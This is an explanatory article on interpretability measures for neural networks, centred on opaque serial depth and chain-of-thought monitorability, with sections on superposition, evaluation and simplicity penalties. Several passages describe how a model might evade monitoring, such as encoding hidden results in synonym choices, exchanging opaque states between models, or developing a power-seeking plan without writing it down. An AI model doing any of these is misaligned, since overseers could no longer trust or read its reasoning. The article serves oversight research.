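# Interpretability measures for neural network design and training

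## What is being measured, and at which stage

An interpretability measure is a number meant to track how well people can understand how a neural network produces its outputs. Some measures require only the network's design. Others require its trained weights, and a few require the text it writes while working on a problem, so which measures developers can use depends on the stage of development.

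A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, repeated operations. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many neurons each has, and what feeds into what. Activations are the values the neurons take for a particular input, so they change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

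Training sets the weights. The builder chooses a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. Gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. Language models are usually trained in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into something like an assistant, partly through imitation of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. During training, the builder saves copies of the network, called checkpoints. The builder specifies how the network learns but not the method it ends up using, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms.

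Most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons. Ignoring some rescaling, the residual stream after the last layer is the sum of its starting values and everything the attention parts and MLPs added, so a researcher can separate out each component's contribution. The model produces one token, appends it to the input and runs again. The working it writes out before its answer is its chain of thought (CoT), which, unlike the residual stream, people can read.

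### Why measure before the network is finished

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable to the extent that someone can explain or present it in terms a person understands. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, add that explanations should ideally be if-then rules, in terms that come from knowledge of the task. They also classify methods by the stage at which they act. Passive methods try to explain a trained network, while active methods change the architecture or the training to make the network more interpretable, most often by adding a term to the loss.

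A developer who takes the active route needs a score to aim for while there is still something to change. The most expensive decision, which network to train, comes first. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give being able to inform this decision as a main advantage of a score that depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers expect to catch fewer problems by reading what recent models write, because more of the computation now happens without appearing in the text.

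Outside the laboratories, the case for interpretability rests on accountability. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for organisations that adopt AI, argues that interpretability should be a design principle from the start. It also notes that few regulations define what a sufficient explanation is or which metric should be used to judge it. Builders therefore have to choose a measure themselves, and must first decide what sort of understanding it should represent.

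### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may tell a user something useful about a prediction without revealing the mechanism. He also distinguished three senses of transparency.

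Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the weights and step through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement could span only a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a million endpoints, but each prediction takes only 20 steps. A network can also do well on one measure and badly on the other.

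Decomposability is a less demanding standard for the reader. It requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that parts can look readable and still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

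Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Deep networks come with no such guarantee. (Humans, Lipton adds, have none of the three forms of transparency.)

"The Mythos of Model Interpretability" concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Zhang and colleagues disagree, at least about how to use the word. Under their definition, the source code of the Linux operating system and a very deep decision tree are both interpretable, however overwhelming. The dispute matters for measurement because the number of parts in a model indicates how simulatable it is, but not whether each part makes sense.

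A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges Lipton's senses as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The inclusion of algorithmic transparency looks doubtful, because a person can work through a network of five neurons by hand without any proof of where its training would converge.

No one will simulate a whole modern language model by hand, so the plausible measures for such models assess either decomposability or the simulatability of a smaller piece, such as a circuit (the part of a network that carries out one behaviour).

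### Superposition

Decomposability would be easy to score if every neuron responded to one concept. Researchers call such a neuron monosemantic, and they call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in very small networks.

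Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along one concept's direction then also picks up minus one half of any other concept that is present. If only one concept is present, a unit that turns negative values into zero removes this interference. If two are present at once, each reads at half its strength. The arrangement therefore works well when concepts seldom occur together, but no single neuron stands for any single concept. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular and so interfere only slightly.

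Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents the basic phenomenon as likely to carry over to real networks, but the detailed geometry as much less certain to do so. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because polysemanticity can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for every concept.

The sharpest challenge comes from Cammarata, who helped to find one of the original examples and now argues, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread them. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and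 found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This claim is narrower, because a neuron might still serve unrelated concepts on different occasions. The companion paper to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the label can depend on what counts as a single concept.

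Barez and colleagues treat superposition as something an architecture permits and a designer can restrict, for instance by forcing most weights or activations to zero. If Cammarata is right, ordinary networks already start close to what such restrictions are supposed to achieve, so a designer may have less to gain from them.

### Three ways of evaluating interpretability

Researchers have to check that any measure captures the sense of transparency it is meant to capture. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways of evaluating interpretability, which differ in how much they involve people.

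Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses using a system's explanations, and the experimenter records whether they find more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the benefit with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, which means that lay participants will do. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output. Barez and colleagues turn the prediction task into a formula:

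explanation utility = P(correct prediction, with the explanation) − P(correct prediction, without it)

If people guess the model's output correctly 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.15. Subtracting the unaided score matters because people can often predict a model's output from common sense alone. Barez and colleagues add that the result depends on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, and vice versa.

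Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, as a proxy for interpretability, because that quantity is easier to measure than interpretability itself.

Almost every measure usable during training is functionally grounded. Gradient descent takes too many steps for anyone to survey people between them, and people's answers have no derivative with respect to the weights. Before training starts, there is no behaviour to show people. Cost limits human testing even in research devoted to human judgement. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced study of explanations for neurons in vision models, could not afford to test every explanation method on people, so it used an automatic score to choose which methods to include. This excluded methods that the score underrated from the human evaluation.

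Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. They also allow it for methods not yet mature, and much of the work on networks in training relies on that allowance. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) followed the recommended order, starting with human experiments, but for mathematical formulas, which are much simpler models. To derive a score, it asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, which tested simulatability, and about its behaviour as one variable moved within an interval, which tested decomposability. The study notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring either property.

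Skipping the validation is risky, as automatic scores for written explanations of neurons have shown. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made massive changes to the concept labels that such scores rely on, and many common metrics did not change. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) rebuilt the test items of delphi, a tool in which a judge decides whether the highlighted tokens in a passage fit an explanation. With one setting of the tool, a rule that ignored the explanation and checked only whether one fixed position was highlighted scored 0.994. The same kind of rule at another position, where the shortcut cancels out, scored 0.491. The high-scoring position was chosen after the fact, so 0.994 is a best case for the shortcut, but it shows that a high score on those items need not reflect the explanation. These scores are for finished networks.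 Measures taken during training have mostly had less scrutiny, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more reliable.

### What exists at each stage

| Stage | What the builder has | Measures that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture on paper | Layers, connections, training recipe, planned deployment | Opaque serial depth; whether predictions must pass through a layer of named concepts |
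| Pretraining | Weights, activations and loss at every checkpoint | Weight sparsity (share of weights that are exactly zero); modularity (how far the network divides into loosely connected groups); circuit size; share of neurons with one job |
| Post-training | All of the above, plus answers and written reasoning | Monitorability; what the model can do without writing out its reasoning |
| Finished checkpoint | A fixed network, and time to study it | Accuracy and stability of simple explanations; full user studies |

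Each row adds evidence to the rows above it, and a bad score becomes harder to act on further down. A design is easy to change before training, but two networks with the same architecture can turn out very different after training. The design-stage measure that has received the most attention is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no step people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defined the measure, and Sheffield and colleagues adapted it. Their version deliberately ignores ordinary post-training, even though post-training can make a model's written reasoning much harder to read.

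During pretraining, the builder can track how a score changes from one checkpoint to the next, which isn't possible with a single finished network. The written reasoning that users will later see has mostly not taken shape yet, so the builder has to wait until post-training to measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify aspects of a model's behaviour from what the model reveals. By the last stage, the builder can run every kind of test, including slow ones with people, but a disappointing result may mean paying for another training run.

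### Five questions to put to any measure

1. Can the builder compute it at this stage? A measure that needs activations cannot help to choose between two architectures on paper.

2. What does it cost? Counting the zeros among the weights takes one pass through a file. Finding a circuit means running the network many times with parts switched off, and a user study needs fresh participants for every checkpoint it covers.

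3. Can gradient descent optimize it? Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that formal proxies are often discrete and have no usable derivative. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for undoing superposition, show what happens then. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of units, few of which should be active at once. The natural penalty is the number of active units, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no guidance from it. Researchers penalise the sum of the units' absolute values instead, which is a proxy for a proxy.

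4. Does it track human understanding? Only a comparison with people can settle this, through either of the evaluations that involve them. A plausible argument that simpler must mean clearer does not replace the comparison.

5. Can it improve while understanding does not? With the sparse autoencoder it can, and easily. Halve every unit's value and double the weights that read from the units: the output is identical, the penalty has fallen by half, and exactly as many units are active as before. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers block this by holding those outgoing weights at a fixed length. They could do so because someone had spotted the loophole.

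A measure can also make a network look more interpretable than it is when nobody has optimized for that measure. Tigges and colleagues found that one model could do without the weakest 92% or so of its neuron activations on each token, with a 2.9% rise in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. A person tracing the computation has to follow all of those neurons, whatever share of the total they make up.

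## Opaque serial depth: scoring an architecture before it is trained

A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers. To perform more, it has to write a token and start another pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concluded that long reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, must therefore pass through the written text, where people can read it. The argument is informal, depends on the architecture, and doesn't specify how long the reasoning has to be. Opaque serial depth quantifies how much sequential reasoning a given architecture can do without writing any of it down.

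### The definition

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind borrow the idea of circuit depth from complexity theory, where a circuit is a computation drawn as a graph of simple operations. In their circuits, each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited processors.

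One function can have many circuits. Someone who adds eight numbers one after another needs seven steps. Someone who adds them in pairs gets four sums, then two, then one, and needs only three. The depth of a network is therefore the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f and have a size polynomial in S, of the longest path in C

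Here S is the number of parameters in the network. Taking the minimum means that the result doesn't depend on how a programmer wrote the code, or on whether a rescaling operation counts as a separate layer. The size limit excludes giant tables that list the right output for every possible input. Such a table can compute any function in few steps, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. "Polynomial in S" means that the circuit can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters.

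The next step is to mark the nodes that people can read. For an ordinary language model these are the tokens of the prompt and every token the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole run as one large circuit, made of many copies of the network joined by tokens. For each readable node u, let f_u be the function that computes it from the readable nodes before it. Then:

opaque serial depth = the maximum, over readable nodes u, of Depth(f_u)

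For a model that reasons in text, opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass at the maximum context length, however many tokens the model writes.

Researchers can't search all possible circuits for the shallowest one, so they write down one circuit that computes the function and measure its depth. The minimum can be no higher than this, so all the published figures are upper bounds. Once people have agreed on which nodes are readable, a low figure guarantees that the minimum is low, but a high figure may only mean that no one has found a shallower circuit.

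### Working out a score

The algorithm starts at a readable node and works backwards. At each operation, it adds the number of steps that operation takes to the largest total among the operations that feed into it, and it stops whenever it reaches another readable node. Adding up n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up, because pairs can be added in parallel.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Only the input and the output are readable.

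| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Turn negatives into zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per neuron) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per neuron) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The four neurons in a layer work in parallel, so each layer counts once, and the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight neurons per layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take one more step, and the depth would rise to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons to the original network would raise the depth to 13. If people could read the original network's first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would run from there to the output, and the depth would fall to 7.

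The same procedure, carried out by hand on Google's Gemma 3 models, gives these bounds:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and add 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole context of 32,768 tokens and add 181 each. The input token lookup, the final rescaling and the output add another 48, for a total depth of 4,490. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and 2.6 times the depth, which grows nearly in line with the number of layers.

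Such calculations take hours and are easy to get wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that reads a network's code and returns a bound in seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds are 27% to 29% higher than those found by hand, because it misses some ways to do the computation in fewer steps. For instance, it may count an extra step for adding a constant to a sum when the constant could have been included as another term.

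They tried the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. It calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they suggested that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and a context of about 128,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design. The difference in layers alone would account for more than half of the gap.

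Three months later, the same program gave the opposite result. At a context of 256,000 tokens, its bound was 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) attributes the inflated mixture-of-experts bounds to a sorting step. The software sorts tokens by expert for efficiency and then undoes the sorting, so the step adds nothing to the true depth, but the program still counts it. It is not yet known whether mixture-of-experts models are actually shallower than dense ones.

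### How depth grows with the design

The exact figures matter less than the way they grow. Suppose a network has L layers and activations of width D, and handles T tokens, of which R are reasoning steps. Leaving out constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find:

| Design | What an unreadable path can do | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Climb the layers once | L × (log T + log D) |
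| Recurrent network | Climb the layers, and also move from token to token within a layer | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Climb the layers, return to the first layer and repeat, R times | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent opaque memory | Continue from a state stored in an earlier session | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion with only tokens between steps | Climb the layers once | Depth of one pass |

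In a transformer, every time a path moves to a later token it also moves up a layer, so with 60 layers it can make at most 60 such moves. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer, so with 100,000 tokens a path can make about 100,000 moves. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so the steps that would have been readable text become part of one long unreadable path. The table assumes people can't interpret those activations.

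A recurrent architecture can have low opaque serial depth because the measure uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. For example, the pairing trick computes a running total, which looks serial, in a logarithmic number of steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a recurrent architecture, allows a similar shortcut. Its opaque serial depth is therefore only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's, even when the software runs it one token at a time.

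*Opaque* depth also differs from total depth. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that writes tokens as usual and in parallel passes a continuous state from each step to the next. Its total serial depth grows as T × L, as in an ordinary transformer that writes T tokens. In the ordinary model, however, every path from one step's final layer to the next step's first layer runs through a written token. The continuous state bypasses the tokens, so the opaque depth rises from one pass to T passes while the total depth does not change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want high serial depth with low opaque serial depth.

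### DiffusionGemma: one model, two scores

Everything so far depends on which nodes count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a node's contents alone. The other is to ask what training optimized the node for. If it was mainly optimized to imitate human writing, its contents probably mean what they would mean to a person.

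DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, shows how much the choice matters. It fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the representations of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens but, at first glance, not the vectors.

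Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways. The bound is 608,016 if the states between revisions are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model DiffusionGemma was adapted from. The ratios are rough because both models' figures include the spurious sorting. The higher bound assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the bound to about a third.

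To decide between the two, they kept only the most likely tokens in the vectors at every position and revision, and replaced the rest with a uniform background. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed at its normal level when they kept the top eight tokens, or all tokens with a probability above 3%. So the model doesn't seem to need the other information in the vectors.

Engels and colleagues then used 800 real user prompts to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% threshold, even at the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the final text. Most intermediate states are apparently just guesses at the answer. The test is generous, since a token passes if it is among the 50 nearest neighbours of any final token in that range, so about a thousand different tokens could pass at each position. With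 the top-eight rule, many of the surviving tokens fitted no category, especially late in the process. These tokens may be noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

The reasoning may be hard to follow even when the states are readable. In one test the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it. The finished text therefore omitted a step that the calculation depended on. A reader could find the 3 in the earlier revisions, but would still have to work out which tokens had influenced which. Engels and colleagues call their case for the lower score "not airtight" and warn that larger canvases or heavy reinforcement learning could make the states harder to read.

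For this model, the evidence favours a score near 1.1 times Gemma's, but collecting that evidence required a trained network. A builder with only the design would have had two estimates, one about 26 times the other, and no way to choose between them.

### A version that can be settled before training

Sheffield and colleagues, working at the research organisation Redwood Research, first published a variant in September 2026 that replaces most of this judgement with rules. They call a node "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

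- The model began with pretraining on material that people understand, and the node's outputs started as imitations of that material. Code, images and audio count as well as text.
- The node still produces only tokens that got their meanings from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the end of a text.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other type of data.

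They add that, as a consequence, training must not send gradients back through the node. Otherwise gradient descent could adjust the node's outputs as raw numbers to suit the layers that use them, regardless of what the outputs mean to a person.

Training can't lower the score, because the design fixes it. The third condition prevents a designer from lowering it by adding text that only appears readable. Researchers have built systems that translate a model's activations into text and back. A designer could place one between the steps of a latent-reasoning model, so that English appeared at every step. If the translation were accurate enough to restore the activations, the text would be a code for them, whatever the words seemed to mean. The nodes holding that text therefore don't count as readable.

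By these criteria DiffusionGemma has high depth, since its vectors never had a pretrained human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues call the work on reading these vectors worthwhile, but doubt that such methods can replace readable text and expect them to work less well as models grow. The two groups also disagree about models that feed back a weighted mixture of tokens at each reasoning step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixtures as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such mixtures did not appear in pretraining, so they would multiply the score by the number of steps.

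For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". Most of the depth comes from long sums. In each layer, three sums run over about d terms and a fourth runs over the MLP's neurons, usually 4d of them. These four sums produce the four logarithms of d. Attention adds a sum over the context, and the 17 covers everything else.

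A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 (2^12) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2^17) has 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps per layer, or 4,920 in total. Doubling the context adds 60 steps, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 4,920. If the same model took 100 latent reasoning steps before it wrote anything, its score would be 492,000.

The figures of 4,920 and 492,000 cannot be compared with the Gemma 3 figures above, because the two papers allow different basic operations. Sheffield and colleagues count any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one as a single step, and they set a fixed size limit of 10^26 operations. Multiplying two activations by their weights, adding the results and turning a negative sum into zero takes three steps under the earlier rules and one under theirs. They score Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. The small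 network with a depth of 9 turns one number into one number, so under the later rules the whole network is a single step. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way.

On their scale, no open model that reasons in text scores above 17,000. Depth among open models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they estimate that depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about 23 years to match the hundredfold increase from 100 latent steps.

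Developers could raise opaque serial depth by adding layers. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) observe in *Computational depth is all you need* that frontier models have stayed near 100 layers since GPT-3, and they argue that much deeper networks would use compute more efficiently. Present scores are low partly because developers have not built such networks.

### Hard cases

**Garbled reasoning.** The score of Sheffield and colleagues ignores ordinary post-training by design, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into fragments that people can't follow. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how much a reader learns from their reasoning. Counting garbled tokens as unreadable would create a different problem, because the score has no intermediate value for half-legible text. The example model scores 4,920 if its tokens count as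 readable, but 49.2 million if it writes 10,000 reasoning tokens that don't.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth compared with other open models, but Sheffield and colleagues consider this result a flaw in their definition. Each of the model's 61 layers runs two repetitive rescaling procedures of 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200 steps. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. The sorting in mixture-of-experts models causes a similar error, because the measure counts steps regardless of how much reasoning each could contain. Weighting each path by the amount of computation along it might help, but nobody has worked out such a version. Kimi-K3 is a less clear case because its depth comes from a recurrent form of attention that does have learned weights.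 Sheffield and colleagues find it somewhat concerning, though less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

**Looped transformers.** These run the same layers several times for each token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It counts as a 44-layer model for opaque serial depth, which seems right because two loops allow no more serial steps than 44 separate layers would. But a builder may be able to change the number of loops after training, so a score calculated for one setting may not hold for another. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay prompted by reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped, cites an experimental model that was trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64. Some looped designs also let the early loops for one token read what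 the late loops stored for previous tokens. Unreadable paths can then run from token to token, and depth grows with the length of the text even if the number of loops stays small.

**Models that exchange opaque states.** If one model passes activations to another, the score counts the whole path through both. It doesn't capture breadth. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each complete one pass and send their activations to another copy, which combines them in one more pass. The unreadable computation is about 1,001 times that of a single pass, but the depth has only doubled. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that models could communicate in worrying ways by sharing parts of their stored attention states, with only a small rise in depth. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the largest amount of computation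 in any group of models whose exchanges don't pass through readable tokens.

### What a low score shows

A model with a low score can take fewer dependent steps without showing them in its text. Sheffield and colleagues think this matters for plans that a model has to develop and revise, such as a strategy for gaining power over a long period. If one pass is too shallow for such a plan, some of it should appear in the text.

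It is still unclear how low the score must be. The essay on Astra reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has put the argument to specialists in circuit complexity. So far they agree that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and Irving calls a limit in the hundreds (of layers, according to the essay) "a fake bound". Current models have around 100 layers, which may already be too deep for the theory to guarantee much.

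Fabien Roger, quoted in the same essay, sets a much looser threshold, though neither threshold is based on an experiment. Roger considers a model to rely mainly on text as long as no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses text. Roger counts about 400 operations for a pass through GPT-3, or around four per layer, whereas the formula above gives 82 per layer for the example model. By Roger's count, the example with 100 latent steps would use about 24,000 operations, well under the limit, even though Sheffield and colleagues want the measure to flag this kind of design.

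The score also places almost no limit on parallel computation. A shallow circuit can be very wide, so a model can evaluate many options at once in a single pass. Misbehaviour that takes little planning, such as slanting an answer to please the user, may need few serial steps. The score does not measure how much of the available depth a model uses. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in a typical transformer contribute very little to its predictions, so two models with the same bound may do different amounts of serial work.

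Neither paper on opaque serial depth compares the scores with how well people understand the models. The closest evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, which was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. This fits the lower of DiffusionGemma's two scores, but this is only one model, and it wrote most of its answers over several canvases, one after another, much as an ordinary model writes tokens.

Finally, the score does not depend on whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer could in theory hide a computation in its written reasoning so well that no reader would detect it. For example, a model might write fluently about one subject while using its choice of synonyms to encode intermediate results for another. Every token would still count as readable, so the score would remain 4,920.

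## Simplicity: how much of the network a person must follow

Even a model with low opaque serial depth can have billions of weights for a person to check. Measures of simplicity count the things a person must follow, such as the questions on a path through a decision tree or the connections in a circuit. They are the most direct attempts to measure what Lipton called simulatability. Researchers have also trained networks to keep these counts low.

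### A decision tree that imitates the network

People can step through a decision tree easily if its paths are short. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, turned this into a training penalty called tree regularization, which favours networks that a small tree can imitate. To score a network, they:

1. run it on reference inputs from the training data and round each output to yes or no;
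2. fit a decision tree that reproduces those answers, rather than the true labels;
3. count the questions the tree asks about each input, and take the average.

If 90 inputs out of 100 need 3 questions and the other 10 need 13, the average path length is 4. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the total size of the tree, which would penalise a tree that settles most cases quickly and needs long paths only for a few outliers. Training then minimises:

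total loss on the training examples + λ × Ω(W)

Here W stands for the network's weights, Ω(W) is the average path length, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. Fitting a tree is not a smooth operation, so Ω has no usable gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network to predict the path length from the first network's weights, and used the gradient of that prediction instead. The second network learns from pairs of weights and true path lengths by minimising the squared error of its predictions. These examples go out of date as the main network changes, so the second network must be retrained periodically. In a speech experiment with retraining every 25 passes through the data, each pass took 2,191 seconds on average, compared with 2,116 for a standard penalty on large weights.

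The main tests used recurrent networks on the speech recordings and on records of 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On an artificial task, tree-regularized networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks with standard penalties needed a path length of more than 25 to do the same. On the sepsis data, tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths between 2 and 10. Tree-regularized networks also usually outperformed decision trees of similar complexity trained directly on the data.

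A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was odder, because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death and some with organ failure a low one.

But the specialist was reading the tree, not the network. The tree and the network agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree's answer differed from the network's in almost one case in five. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* points out that the network itself is therefore not strictly simulatable. Some of its advantage over a plain tree may come from the cases where they disagree.

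In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) addressed poor fits by using separate small trees for regions of the data that people define in advance. The method still needs inputs that people can ask sensible questions about, such as blood pressure but not pixels. The second network also takes every weight of the first as an input, which is manageable for a network with a few hundred units but not for a language model with billions of weights.

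### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simplified the network itself instead of using an imitation. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be exactly zero. Each MLP neuron therefore connects to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, rather than to all of them as in an ordinary transformer. This makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

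After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the fraction kept usually falls steadily over the first half of the run, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero.

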